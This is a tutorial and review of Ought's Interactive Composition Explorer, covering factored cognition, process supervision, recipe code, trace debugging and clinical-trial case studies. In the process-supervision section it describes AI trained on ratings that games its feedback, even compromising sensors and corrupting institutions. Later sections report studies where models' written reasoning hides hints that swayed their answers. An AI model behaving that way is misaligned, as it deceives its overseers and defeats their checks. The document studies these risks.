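# Ought's Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE): debugging language model programs step by step

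## What ICE is, why Ought built it, and whether to use it today

The Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE) is an open-source Python library and trace viewer for language model programs. These programs are ordinary code that calls a language model several times and passes results from one call to the next. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, released ICE in September 2022 and used it to build programs that answer questions about scientific papers.

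Ought built ICE to help developers find the step where a language model program went wrong. For example, a program might read reports of clinical trials and try to name the placebo in each. It asks the model which paragraphs look relevant, then asks for an answer based on those paragraphs, which comes to hundreds of calls over a batch of papers. If an answer is wrong, the program may have picked the wrong paragraph, or the model may have misread the right one. The developer can't tell which from the answer alone, but needs to know to fix the program. ICE stores the inputs and outputs of every function the developer marks for tracing and shows the run in a browser as a tree of calls. The developer can follow the tree to the call where good input led to bad output. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023), Ought's paper on the tool and the workflow around it, calls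 ICE a debugger and describes it as suitable for runs with hundreds to thousands of model calls.

In ICE, a recipe is a program that describes how to break a task down, and an agent is whatever answers a single call, which can be a language model, a person, or a person who sees the model's suggestion. ICE allows human agents because of how it defines a recipe. According to Ought's *Interactive Composition Explorer* page in the Python package index, if a human did each step of a recipe well, in isolation, the overall answer would be good. A recipe is therefore a claim about the task, and it should hold whichever model runs it.

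### Factored cognition

That definition comes from an older research programme on factored cognition, the idea of doing complex reasoning as many small, mostly independent tasks. Ought's *Factored Cognition* page introduces the idea with a thought experiment. A person with a computer and fifteen minutes can look up facts and weigh a few considerations, but she cannot answer a question from a branch of physics she has never heard of. Suppose she has 100 assistants, each a fast copy of herself who gets the same fifteen minutes to think but returns an answer at once, and each assistant has 100 assistants of its own. These two layers contain 10,100 helpers and provide roughly 2,500 hours of thinking, although nobody works for more than fifteen minutes. Ought left open which tasks such a tree of assistants could do.

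Small, explicit tasks are useful for machine learning because they produce training data. If people write down their deliberation as short steps, a model can learn to imitate the steps, and a program can then apply that model repeatedly. This loop is central to Iterated Distillation and Amplification, alignment researcher Paul Christiano's proposal for building capable AI systems that still do what people want.

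### Supervising the process or the outcome

Ought cared about small steps because it thought people should train and check AI systems through process supervision, which means checking or rewarding the individual steps of reasoning. Outcome-based training judges only the final result. Suppose a health ministry asks a model how a new vaccine will affect the population over thirty years. Nobody can score that forecast until the thirty years are up, so until then outcome-based training can rely only on people's opinions of how good the forecast looks. But the ministry can already check the studies and assumptions behind the forecast, and whether the conclusion follows from them.

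Ought's essay *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) gives two reasons for preferring process. One is that we can trust some results only because of how people arrived at them. Engineers had no record of similar telescopes to go on, but they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and its deployment plan. Data on outcomes is plentiful for tasks like keeping people engaged with videos or persuading them in a short conversation, but hard or impossible to get for policy, institutional planning or alignment research. Ought therefore expected that AI trained only on outcomes would get good at persuasion well before it got good at advice.

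The other reason is that feedback on outcomes can reward answers that only look good. Ratings only approximate quality, and a system under enough pressure to raise its ratings will do so in whatever way is easiest. In Ought's worst case, that includes compromising sensors and corrupting institutions. Reppert and colleagues describe a milder failure, in which the output looks systematic but is worse in exactly the ways that are hard to measure.

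This second reason is weaker than the essay suggests, because people who judge steps can also be fooled by a step that looks sound but isn't. Process supervision helps to the extent that a short step is easier to check than a long answer. That is plausible for "does this paragraph mention a placebo?" and much less obvious for "is this assumption about birth rates reasonable?"

Most real systems fall between the two extremes. Ought's example is WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answers questions by searching the web. It keeps recognisable steps, such as writing a query and extracting passages, but learns its search strategy from ratings of the final answer. Ought's own work with ICE was also mixed. "Supervision" meant that a developer inspected individual steps and rewrote the program, and Reppert and colleagues note that the developer always had the correct answers available. Those tasks therefore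 differ from the thirty-year forecast. They can show that the workflow repairs programs when somebody knows the right answer, but extending that result to questions without known answers is an extrapolation.

Ought built ICE because it expected process supervision to lose to outcome-based training by default. A developer can nearly always improve the score of a program made of meaningful parts by training all the parts together on one overall metric, but with enough of this training the parts stop being meaningful on their own. Computer vision and language processing had both moved from structured systems to end-to-end ones in this way. At the start of 2023, models were still weak enough that hard tasks needed several calls, which gave the step-by-step approach a temporary lead, but Reppert and colleagues predicted that outcome-based training would "eventually crush" it without better infrastructure.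 Most of the 35 earlier works in their survey table propose new ways of splitting tasks or of training models on the pieces, and only six contribute a tool, a gap ICE was meant to help fill.

### The case against factoring

The main objection to factored cognition is that hard problems can't be split into pieces that someone can solve without understanding the whole. In engineering, for example, the best fix for a problem with a laser is sometimes a different algorithm, and a hardware problem sometimes disappears once somebody notices that the customer wanted something slightly different. To spot either solution, one person has to understand much of the project. Ten people can build something together if they talk constantly, but if a hundred people each put in a tenth of the time instead, the project will probably fail.

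Ought ran a relevant experiment called relay programming, in which participants took turns on a mathematical programming puzzle. Each had a few minutes and the notes from earlier participants. According to one participant, people spent their turns catching up and repeated one another's work, until somebody ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle alone. This is a second-hand anecdote about one kind of puzzle with very short turns, though critics of the approach say it matches Ought's own write-up.

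Errors also accumulate. EleutherAI, an open research group, found in a test that a language model made more mistakes as the problems became more deeply nested. The group identified a major problem for factored cognition, which is that every step has to be right for the final answer to be valid. If each of $n$ steps succeeds independently with probability $p$ and the answer needs all of them, the program succeeds with probability $p^n$, so 100 steps at 99% reliability give a correct answer only about 37% of the time. Real programs can do better by repeating a step or adding another call to verify it.

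Defenders reply that a tree of model calls differs from a company because copies of one model have no careers to protect. A developer can also work out an elaborate protocol once and give it to every copy, whereas a company has to train each new employee. Critics answer that the main problem is persuasive wrong answers, not office politics. Even among well-meaning workers, these answers tend to get passed further up the tree than dull correct ones, and a bigger tree produces more of them. Ought did not expect to eliminate end-to-end training, and its more modest fallback position was that reducing it still helps.

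The objection seriously weakens the ambitious claim that nearly all difficult thinking can be factored. It matters much less for ICE as Ought used it, because a developer who could see the whole task chose the split by hand, and the tasks, such as finding the placebo in a trial report, divide fairly naturally. Success on them is little evidence about tasks that don't divide so naturally.

### From human experiments to Elicit

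Before ICE, Ought built tools to help people break questions into parts, including Patchwork, an open-source command-line program, and Mosaic, a prototype web app. It also ran experiments with human participants. In one, reported in January 2020, participants evaluated arguments about movie reviews one step at a time.

ICE came out in September 2022 together with the Factored Cognition Primer, a tutorial that teaches the approach through worked examples such as recursive question-answering and debate. Ought announced both on 6 October and said ICE had already been useful in its work on Elicit, the research assistant it was developing to find academic papers and extract information from them. The January 2023 paper reports accuracy gains on three kinds of question about papers, and its case studies all came from the work on Elicit. Later in 2023, two of the paper's authors applied the same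 idea to checking summaries claim by claim.

Ought (2023) announced in September 2023 that it had spun Elicit off as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social mission, and had sold it the intellectual property. Most of the staff moved to Elicit, which left Ought, the owner of ICE, with almost no staff. Elicit had raised $9 million and reported more than 200,000 researchers using it every month. Ought kept an equity stake and expected to operate minimally for the next few years, but said it might resume work if Elicit made money for its investors.

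### Should you install it now?

ICE is not a good choice for a new project. The last *ought-ice* release listed on piwheels, which packages Python software for the Raspberry Pi, is version 0.5.0 from 22 February 2023, seven months before the spin-off.

The ICE repository has had little recent activity, but Ought has not formally closed it. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, listed it as unarchived, with a last push on 7 April 2025, 22 open issues and a permissive MIT licence. SourcePulse's *ice by oughtinc* page suggests a further commit around the start of 2026, with no new issues or pull requests in the preceding month, but the page also lists the wrong licence and deserves little weight. In March 2026 Ought's GitHub page still included the project among its public repositories. Someone seems to update the code occasionally, but there has been no packaged release for nearly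 four years.

ICE requires Python 3.9, 3.10 or 3.11, and on Windows it runs only inside WSL, Microsoft's Linux layer. It depends on thirty other packages, many of which have changed a lot since early 2023, so installing it is likely to cause version conflicts. Ought still labels the library "pre-1.0" and warns that its interface may change at any point.

The models are a bigger obstacle. ICE dates from the time of OpenAI's GPT-3 family, and according to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company shut down text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, two of the standard models of that period, on 4 January 2024. It recommended gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as the replacement, but later scheduled that model for shutdown on 28 September 2026, and gpt-3.5-turbo and the original gpt-4 for 23 October. By November, OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns no longer included any of them, which is consistent with their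 having been shut down on schedule. A recipe that calls one of these models by name will fail until someone changes it to use a current one. This should be possible, because ICE lets users define new agents and its tracing works on any asynchronous Python function, but a maintained tool would spare you the work.

An outside developer adapted ICE's viewer for LangChain, a Python library for chaining model calls. The developer preferred it to LangChain's own tracer, partly because ICE's viewer colours the parts of a prompt that the program filled in, but acknowledged that LangChain's tracer had better support.

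Safety researchers now have other viewers, built mostly for agents in the current sense of the word: models that choose their own next action and use tools. Three are worth knowing:

- Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, is a full evaluation framework that can run agents in sandboxes and shows each transcript alongside its score.
- Docent, from the non-profit lab Transluce, uses language models to search large collections of transcripts for a behaviour that the researcher describes in plain words.
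- IBM's Agent Trajectory Explorer, which Desmond, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Trajectory Explorer*, describe, lets a user mark individual thoughts and actions as good or bad.

ICE keeps one advantage over the IBM tool, which shows a run as a linear sequence of thought, action and observation. Desmond and colleagues acknowledge that trees are harder to display and understand. An ICE trace is already a tree because it follows the structure of the developer's code.

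The two good reasons to install ICE today are to work through the Primer, whose exercises use it, and to rerun Ought's experiments. In either case, Python 3.11 is the version to use, and you can expect to write an agent for a current model before anything runs.

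## Writing a recipe and reading its trace

A recipe is an ordinary Python file. The one below contains three notes about an imaginary trial. It scores each note for relevance to a question, then answers the question using the highest-scoring note. This is a small version of select-then-generate, the method used in the earlier placebo example.

```python
from fvalues import F
from ice.recipe import recipe
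from ice.utils import map_async

NOTES = ["The trial ran in two towns.",
         "Nurses visited every week.",
         "The control group drank sugar syrup."]

def make_prompt(note, question):
    return F(f'Note: "{note}"\nIs "{question}" answered here? Yes or No.\nReply:')

async def score(note, question):
    probs, _ = await recipe.agent().classify(
        prompt=make_prompt(note, question), choices=(" Yes", " No"))
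    return probs.get(" Yes", 0.0)

async def answer(question: str = "What did the control group drink?"):
    scores = await map_async(NOTES, lambda n: score(n, question))
    best = NOTES[scores.index(max(scores))]
    prompt = F(f'Note: "{best}"\nQuestion: {question}\nReply: "')
    return await recipe.agent().complete(prompt=prompt, stop='"')

recipe.main(answer)
```

Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing (2022), in *Factored Cognition Primer*, explain each of these parts:

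- `recipe.main` sets the entry point and turns on tracing for every top-level async function in the file. It has to be at the bottom, and the entry point has to be async.
- An `async` function is one that Python can pause at the word `await` while it waits for a reply, so that other calls can run in the meantime.
- `recipe.agent()` returns whatever will answer the call. Its `complete` method takes a prompt and returns the text that follows. Here `stop='"'` ends the reply at the first double quote, which closes the quotation mark at the end of the prompt.
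- `classify` takes a prompt and a list of choices and returns a probability for each choice. Some agents also return an explanation, which this recipe throws away.
- `map_async` applies a function to every item in a list and runs the model calls in parallel.

Running the file prints the answer and a link to the trace. The trace is a tree of calls with `answer` at the top. Three `score` calls appear below it, each with a `classify` call inside, and the final `complete` call comes after them.

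### Putting a person in the model's place

By default a recipe runs in `machine` mode, which in 2022 usually used GPT-3. Adding `--mode human` to the command sends every prompt to you at the command line. In `augmented` mode you also see the model's answer and can accept or replace it.

A person can take over any step in ICE because an agent works only from its prompt. According to Ought, an agent handles only small tasks of a fixed shape, such as completing a text or choosing between options. It has no information about which recipe is calling it and keeps nothing in memory between calls, so everything it needs has to be in the prompt. In the Primer's debate recipe, for example, two agents, Alice and Bob, take turns arguing about whether to legalise drugs. The program keeps the list of turns and pastes all of it into each new prompt, with the speaker's own lines relabelled "You", so anyone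 who reads the prompt can take the next turn.

Human mode is therefore an easy way to test a decomposition. If you can't do a step using only the prompt on your screen, the prompt is probably missing something, and a better model won't fix that. But people remember earlier steps. Someone who has just read paragraph 4 may use it when judging paragraph 9, which makes the recipe look better than it is.

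### What ICE records, and what it skips

ICE stores the inputs, outputs and source code of each traced function, along with any custom values the developer chooses to log. Developers can trace async functions that `recipe.main` doesn't cover by adding a decorator, a one-line marker above the function.

ICE can also store how the program put a prompt together. Most prompts are f-strings, Python strings with slots in braces that Python fills in when the program runs. The result is normally plain text that doesn't show which words came from a slot. Wrapping the f-string in `F`, from the small library *fvalues*, keeps that information. If `x` is 1.2345 and the slot is `{x * 2:.2f}`, `F` stores the source code `x * 2`, the value 2.469 and the printed text "2.47". The result still behaves like a normal string, but it's easy to lose the extra information by accident. Hall (2023) warns in *ICE UI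 guide* that `F(f"...").strip()` keeps it but `F(f"...".strip())` doesn't, and that joining several strings needs `F(separator).join(...)`.

ICE doesn't trace synchronous functions, on the assumption that they are simple and fast. Prompt builders and parsers are usually synchronous, so many bugs occur in functions that the trace omits. In the example above, `make_prompt` never appears in the trace. If it put the question in the wrong slot, the only sign would be a strange prompt in the input of `classify`.

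Faults in parsing are harder to notice. One of the Primer's recipes asks the model for a list of subquestions and splits the reply at every line break. If the model opened with "Here are some subquestions:", that line would become a subquestion too, and the program would answer it. Catching this requires comparing the raw reply from `complete` with the list returned by the function that called it. If a helper function causes trouble more than once, making it async and calling it with `await` will give it its own place in the trace.

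### Using the viewer

The viewer has three parts: a tree of calls in the order they ran, a table of calls that you can sort and filter, and a detail pane for the selected call. Reppert and colleagues describe starting with the tree to see the overall shape of the run, then using the table to look at all the calls of one kind, and then using the detail pane to read the exact prompt behind one unexpected result.

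You can click through the tree in a small run, but in a large one the dropdown menu at the top is a better place to start. It lists every traced function with the number of times it ran, which can reveal a bug. For example, if a paper has 60 paragraphs and the scoring function ran 59 times, the program dropped a paragraph. Choosing a function highlights its calls in the tree and lists them in the table, so you can look for a call that differs from the rest.

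Hall explains three buttons whose behaviour isn't obvious. "Expand" opens the parts of the tree needed to show every highlighted call but never closes anything, so the screen fills up quickly. "Hide others" then leaves only the highlighted calls and the calls above and below them. "Collapse all" resets the tree, whereas closing the top node leaves the calls below it expanded, so they reappear when you open it again.

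The detail pane shows everything ICE stored for one call. In prompts built with `F`, each coloured slot has a tooltip with the code that produced it. When an answer is wrong, it's usually quickest to read the prompt of the last model call first. If that prompt contains the information needed for a correct answer, the fault is in that call. Otherwise, you work backwards to find where the information disappeared.

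### Tracing a broken answer about a trial

The Primer's main example answers the question "What was the study population?" using a real paper, *Mass azithromycin distribution for reducing childhood mortality in sub-Saharan Africa* (Keenan, Bailey and colleagues, 2018). The trial, which covered 1,533 communities in Malawi, Niger and Tanzania, tested whether giving young children an antibiotic twice a year reduces deaths.

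ICE loads the PDF as a list of paragraphs. The recipe asks the model about each paragraph separately, checking whether it answers the question, and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. The first paragraph, which states the trial's hypothesis, scores 0.025. In the Primer's run of the same question over the whole paper, that paragraph scores 0.024, although the prompt appears to be identical. Running a program again doesn't necessarily reproduce the first result, which is a good reason to keep a trace.

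The Primer prints 13 of the scores, and the highest is 0.466. The model gives each of those paragraphs a less than even chance of answering the question, but the recipe keeps the top three whatever their scores. The highest-ranked paragraph describes how many communities were eligible and doesn't mention the children's ages. The details about the children must have come from one of the other two, so the recipe would have missed them if it had kept only one paragraph.

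The last step pastes the three paragraphs into a question-answering prompt. The printed answer describes children 1 to 59 months old who "weighed at least 38", and there it stops. In the trial, children had to weigh at least 3,800 grams, so the answer has lost the end of the number as well as the unit. The Primer doesn't comment on this, but it makes a useful exercise. Several faults could produce the same broken sentence:

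| Possible cause | What the trace would show |
|---|---|
| The PDF parser damaged the sentence | The paragraph already ends at "38" when it enters the scoring step |
| The selection step missed the right paragraph | None of the three selected paragraphs mentions the weight limit |
| Three long paragraphs left too little room for a reply | The full figure is in a very long prompt, and the reply breaks off |
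| The model produced a double quote, which triggered `stop` | The full figure is in the prompt, and the reply breaks off |
| The model simply ended its reply early | The full figure is in the prompt, and the reply breaks off |
| Someone lost the ending when pasting the answer into the tutorial | The output of `complete` contains the whole sentence |

Bad selection is the least likely cause, because "38" matches the start of the true figure and the model probably read it somewhere. A low default limit on reply length is also unlikely, since other answers in the Primer use the same `complete` call and are more than twice as long. But the models of the time had room for only 2,048 tokens (roughly 7,000 characters), and Stuhlmüller and colleagues warn that three paragraphs will sometimes overflow the prompt.

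With the trace, you could immediately confirm or rule out the first two causes and the last one. You might not be able to distinguish an accidental stop from an early ending, because both leave the same text. To tell them apart, you would change the stop string and run the step again. ICE caches language model calls on disk, so you may need to delete the cache to get a fresh reply to an unchanged prompt.

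### A recipe that calls itself

The Primer's recursive recipe first has the model split a question into two to five subquestions. It then answers those in parallel and gives the answers to the model as background for the original question. A `depth` setting controls how many layers of subquestions there are. At depth 0 the model answers the question directly. At depth 1 there is one layer, and at depth 2 each subquestion gets subquestions of its own.

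The example question is "What is the effect of creatine on cognition?" At depth 0, GPT-3's answer was that creatine improves cognition in people with Alzheimer's disease and other forms of dementia. At depth 1, the answer was that the effect is mixed, and at depth 2, that it is inconclusive. The deeper answers sound more careful but aren't necessarily more accurate. No step looked anything up, and the Primer doesn't compare the answers with a trusted source.

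The intermediate steps give some reason for doubt. One of the five subquestions, "How does creatine affect cognition?", repeated the original question. Another was about side effects, but in one run the reply was that some studies found an improvement and others found no significant effect, with no mention of side effects. Nearly the same sentence appears in the final answers at depths 1 and 2, so some of their apparent balance may come from a subcall that answered the wrong question. The final answer doesn't show this, but it takes about a minute to find in a trace.

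The number of calls grows quickly with depth. Suppose every question produces $k$ subquestions. A question at depth $d$ needs one call to write the subquestions, one to give the final answer, and all the calls for $k$ questions at depth $d-1$:

$$C(0) = 1, \qquad C(d) = 2 + k \cdot C(d-1)$$

With $k = 5$, that gives 7 calls at depth 1, 37 at depth 2 and 187 at depth 3. The waiting time grows much more slowly because `map_async` runs the subquestions in parallel. The longest chain of calls that must run one after another is $2d + 1$, so depth 3 takes about as long as seven consecutive calls if the model provider allows enough simultaneous requests.

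ICE needs a viewer because a person can read seven prompts in a terminal but not 187. At depth 2, the dropdown should list 31 calls to the answering function and 6 to the function that writes subquestions. If the counts are lower, the tree shows where the model wrote fewer than five subquestions.

### What happens inside a call

A trace contains everything that passes between calls but nothing about how the model gets from a prompt to a reply. This matters most when the reply includes reasoning. In chain of thought, a model writes out its steps and then an answer in the same call. The steps may have produced the answer, or they may be a plausible explanation that had no effect on it. Reppert and colleagues acknowledge that the text can't be used to verify which is true. They address this by generating the reasoning in one call and passing it to another that has no other information from which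 it could solve the task directly, so the answer has to depend on the reasoning.

The creatine recipe doesn't meet that condition. Its last call receives the original question as well as the background, and the depth 0 run shows that the model can answer that question without any background. Even a complete trace therefore wouldn't prove that the subanswers made any difference. A direct test is to change a subanswer and see whether the final answer changes.

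Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, ran a version of this test at the AI company Anthropic. They compared three ways of reasoning on 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four datasets, using a model with the same base as Claude 1.3. The first was ordinary chain of thought. In the second, chain-of-thought decomposition, the model wrote subquestions and answers in a single call. In the third, factored decomposition, it answered each subquestion in a separate call that didn't include the original question, which is close to what the creatine recipe does.

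The researchers then cut the reasoning short, or had the model insert a mistake into one step and rewrite the steps after it, and checked whether the answer changed. In a separate test, the user suggested a wrong answer in the question.

| | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (higher means more reliance on it) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
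| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Separate calls lowered accuracy by about four points but made the final answer depend much more on the visible steps. When the user suggested a wrong answer, factored decomposition was more accurate than chain of thought, with 72.6% correct against 64.7%. The three methods did about equally well under a different bias, in which every example in the prompt had "A" as its correct answer.

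These results only partly support Ought's case for separate calls. Even with factored decomposition, about two thirds of the answers stayed the same after a mistake was added to the reasoning. The final call still included the original question, as in the creatine recipe, so the model could ignore the subanswers. The experiment also covers only one model, from 2023, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues point out that without access to the model's true reasoning, nobody could check the measures against it.

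Current models do much more inside a single call, because developers train them to write long passages of reasoning before they answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested how accurately this reasoning explains the answers of 12 open-weight models. When a hint added to a multiple-choice question changed a model's answer, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. A model's family and training mattered more than its size. The exact rates are uncertain, since in Young's earlier work three ways of classifying the same replies gave results up to 12.9 points apart.

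Young also found keywords acknowledging the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages but only 28.6% of the final answers. A trace that stores only the final answer would miss most of these acknowledgments, so anyone who connects a current model to ICE should log the reasoning passage as a custom value if the provider makes it available.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to this kind of test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That's a fair point about the word "faithful", since an incomplete explanation isn't necessarily false. But an omitted cause can still lead someone debugging a program to the wrong step.

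Correct answers don't rule the problem out either. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) measured how much each step in a model's reasoning depends on earlier text that it shouldn't need according to the stated logic. On mathematical and multi-step questions, this hidden dependence was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was right. A program's final answers could all match the gold standard, a set of trusted answers written by people, even if some of its steps don't do what they appear to do.

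## Finding and repairing the step that fails

Iterated decomposition, Ought's method for improving a program, starts from wrong final answers and works back to the step that caused them. Reppert and colleagues divide it into five steps:

1. Write a minimal decomposition, such as "find the most relevant paragraph, then answer from it".
2. Run it on test cases that have gold-standard answers.
3. Score the results, by hand or with a language model.
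4. Use the traces of the wrong answers to find the subtask that failed.
5. Improve that subtask by splitting it further, giving it more context or rewriting its prompt.

The developer repeats steps 2 to 5 until the program is good enough or the time or money runs out.

To make the gold standards, two workers on Surge, a data-labelling platform, each wrote an answer. Someone at Ought then wrote the final version, usually making substantial changes. Ought also corrected mistakes it noticed later while scoring programs. Developers are most likely to spot a mistake in the gold standard when it disagrees with the program they are working on, so these corrections may have slightly favoured newer programs.

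All three case studies started from the select-then-generate program that Elicit used at the time. A small ranking model, monoT5, picked the paragraph most relevant to the question. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 then answered from that paragraph alone, with instructions to reply "not mentioned" if the answer wasn't there.

### Did the trial use a placebo?

The baseline got this yes-or-no question wrong for 14 of 48 trials, all of which did use a placebo. Each time, monoT5 had failed to pick the paragraph with the clearest evidence of this. In ten cases the program found no evidence of a placebo. In the other four it found a passing mention but the answering step failed to draw the conclusion, so a better answering prompt could have fixed at most those four errors.

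The developers replaced the single paragraph with two lines of reasoning:

- **Trial arms.** An arm is a group of participants who get the same treatment. The program names the arms, describes each one and asks whether any looks like a placebo. If one does, it asks whether participants could tell which arm they were in, and a "yes" turns the result into "Unclear".
- **Paragraph votes.** The program asks the model about every paragraph separately. A single "no placebo" settles the matter, and otherwise a single "placebo" is enough.

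The program answers "yes" if one branch finds a placebo and the other doesn't contradict it. To describe the placebo, it compares paragraphs in pairs to rank them, then answers from several of the best, because papers often scatter the details.

| Method | Was there a placebo? (48 trials) | What was it? (20 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Select-then-generate baseline | 71% | 25% |
| As much of the paper as fits in one prompt | 69% | 30% |
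| Keyword rule | 94% | 10% |
| Final decomposition | 98% | 65% |

The traces showed that the gain on the yes-or-no question came almost entirely from the paragraph votes. Whenever the other branch found a likely placebo, it also concluded that participants might be able to tell which arm they were in, so it ended at "Unclear". In the azithromycin trial, the model described the second arm as receiving the inactive liquid in an identical bottle, then still answered that participants could tell. Half of the program was doing a lot of work that added almost nothing to the result, and this was not visible from the 98% accuracy.

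The keyword rule is a few lines of pattern matching that look for terms such as "open-label" (everyone knows who gets which treatment) and then for "placebo". The full decomposition got only two more of the 48 trials right than this rule did. It was much more useful for descriptions, where it got 13 of 20 (65%) correct and the baseline got 5 (p = 0.025). With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is wide, from about 43% to 82%, and its lead over putting the paper in one prompt is less certain (p = 0.06).

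The two results also overlap. In 14 of the 15 cases where the baseline failed to describe a placebo, it had already answered that there was none, so it never attempted a description. It correctly described five of the six placebos it detected.

### Replacing one step with the right answer

The second case study was about how well participants in each trial arm had kept to the treatment. The baseline was right for 53% of 135 arms. The papers gave this information for only 56 arms, and the baseline wrongly answered "not mentioned" for 51 of them. Always answering "not mentioned" would therefore have been right for 59% of arms, so the baseline was easier to beat than it looks.

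To measure how much of the error came from selection, the developers gave the answering step the correct paragraphs and left everything else unchanged. Accuracy rose 24 points to 77%, so bad selection had caused 24 points of error. The other 23 points came from the answering step, which failed even when given the right text. This method, diagnosis by substitution, works for any step whose correct output a person can supply. It indicates which step to repair first and how much accuracy a perfect repair would add. The estimate can change after other repairs, since a better answering step may answer correctly despite worse selection.

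### The "not mentioned" score

The answering model turned out to be a better judge of relevance than monoT5. For each paragraph, the new selection step measures how strongly text-davinci-002 expects to reply "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt". If that sentence has $t$ tokens, $x_1$ to $x_t$, the score is

$$s = \exp\left(\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

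where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. This is the geometric mean of the probabilities. A high score means that the model expects to find no answer, so low scores mark the relevant paragraphs.

Here is an invented example with a three-token reply. For a paragraph about funding, the probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, which gives a score of 0.87. For a paragraph about participants who dropped out, they are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, which gives 0.36. With a threshold of 0.5, the program would keep only the second paragraph.

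The method needs no training data apart from a few cases for setting the threshold, but the model provider must return token probabilities for text the developer supplies. On the adherence task, the method raised the share of relevant paragraphs found from 9% to 76%.

The traces then showed a fault in the answering step. When a paper described adherence as good and also gave figures, the model often left out the figures. The developers added expert-written answers for other papers to the prompt as worked examples, and the model began to include the figures.

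| Adherence program | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 53% |
| "Not mentioned" selection | 61% |
| The same, plus a step that discards surplus paragraphs | 54% |
| The same, plus a step that adds context to each paragraph | 54% |
| "Not mentioned" selection with worked examples for answering | 70% |
| Baseline with perfect selection | 77% |

Two of the extra steps cancelled most of the gain from better selection. One discarded paragraphs, including relevant ones. When the program had to name the experiments in a paper, this step cut the share of relevant paragraphs kept from 77% to 54%. The other added context, which helped with naming experiments but mostly added noise to questions about adherence. The "not mentioned" score didn't always help either. On the placebo task, a version that used it but kept only the top paragraph scored 65% and 10%, below the original baseline.

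Errors on adherence fell from 64 to 40. Missed answers dropped from 51 to 18, but false positives, where the program gave an answer although the paper had none, doubled from 6 to 12. That could be a bad trade for a literature review, because a gap in a table is easier to notice than a wrong entry.

The same method worked in another field. QASPER is a set of questions about natural language processing papers, with answers from experts. On 100 of these questions, accuracy rose from 38% to 55% with the new selection step and to 69% with worked examples from other QASPER questions. Ought left out questions that needed a table or figure, and its staff judged whether each answer meant the same as the expert's.

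### How far to trust the gains

Ought reports these results on held-out test sets, but the error counts in its diagnoses (14 out of 48 and 64 out of 135) match those sets exactly. Reppert and colleagues say the ideas for the placebo program came from reading a separate validation set, so they may have analysed the test errors after making the repairs. If they analysed them before, the test papers weren't fully held out.

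Ought also tried six variants on the adherence test set and highlighted the best. Some of that variant's lead will be luck. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, give a rough formula for the gain you would expect from picking the best of $k$ variants when none is really better:

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{2\ln k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of test cases and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference in score on each case. If a variant and the baseline differ in correctness on a quarter of the arms, $\sigma$ is about 0.5, and the best of six variants tested on 135 arms would be expected to gain 8 points by luck, compared with the reported gain of 17. The same variant also came first on QASPER and on the tasks of naming experiments and arms, so luck is unlikely to explain all of the gain. But arms from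 the same paper tend to succeed or fail together, so they are weaker evidence than 135 independent cases would be. Reppert and colleagues acknowledge that their p-value of 0.006 is too low for this reason.

Nobody compared developers who used ICE with developers who didn't. Someone who carefully checked wrong answers against the papers might have found the same repairs. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It tested whether language models could find the decisive mistake in 220 failed runs. The models named the right step 17% of the time when given only each step's output, and 30% when given full traces, including inputs and the system's configuration. This supports ICE's practice of recording inputs, although people may benefit more or less than models do.

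### Is it still worth splitting up a paper?

In 2022 a prompt and its answer had to fit in 4,096 tokens, too few for most papers. Reppert and colleagues say that their decompositions helped mostly by making better use of long texts. Current models can read a whole paper in one call, so much of the original reason for the selection step no longer applies.

Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*, gave models the full text of each trial report, with no selection step. They still split the work by question, asking about one item of a reporting checklist per call. GPT-4 was right 84% of the time on a set of 50 labelled trials. Reviewers judged 81% of a cheaper model's decisions on another 70 articles correct and 8% wrong.

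Direct comparisons mostly favour giving the model the full text over retrieving passages, by modest margins. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, mixed each QASPER paper with ten others. Five frontier models scored 0.59 to 0.70 with all eleven papers in the prompt, and 0.51 to 0.57 with the better of two retrieval methods, which supplied only the top three paragraphs. Retrieval also made the models refuse more answerable questions, much as Ought's baseline had done. However, the test had only 38 answerable questions, and its retrieval step compared numerical representations of the text, whereas Ought's had a language model read every paragraph. The difference may be even smaller with a single paper. On questions about language-processing papers, *ScholarStack* (2026) reports scores of 0.690 for retrieval, 0.707 for reading the full text and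 0.725 for its own layered method.

Splitting is more useful when the answer depends on a large part of a long text. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model makes more errors as its input grows, but that splitting the input separates passages that belong together and adds the risk of combining the partial answers badly.

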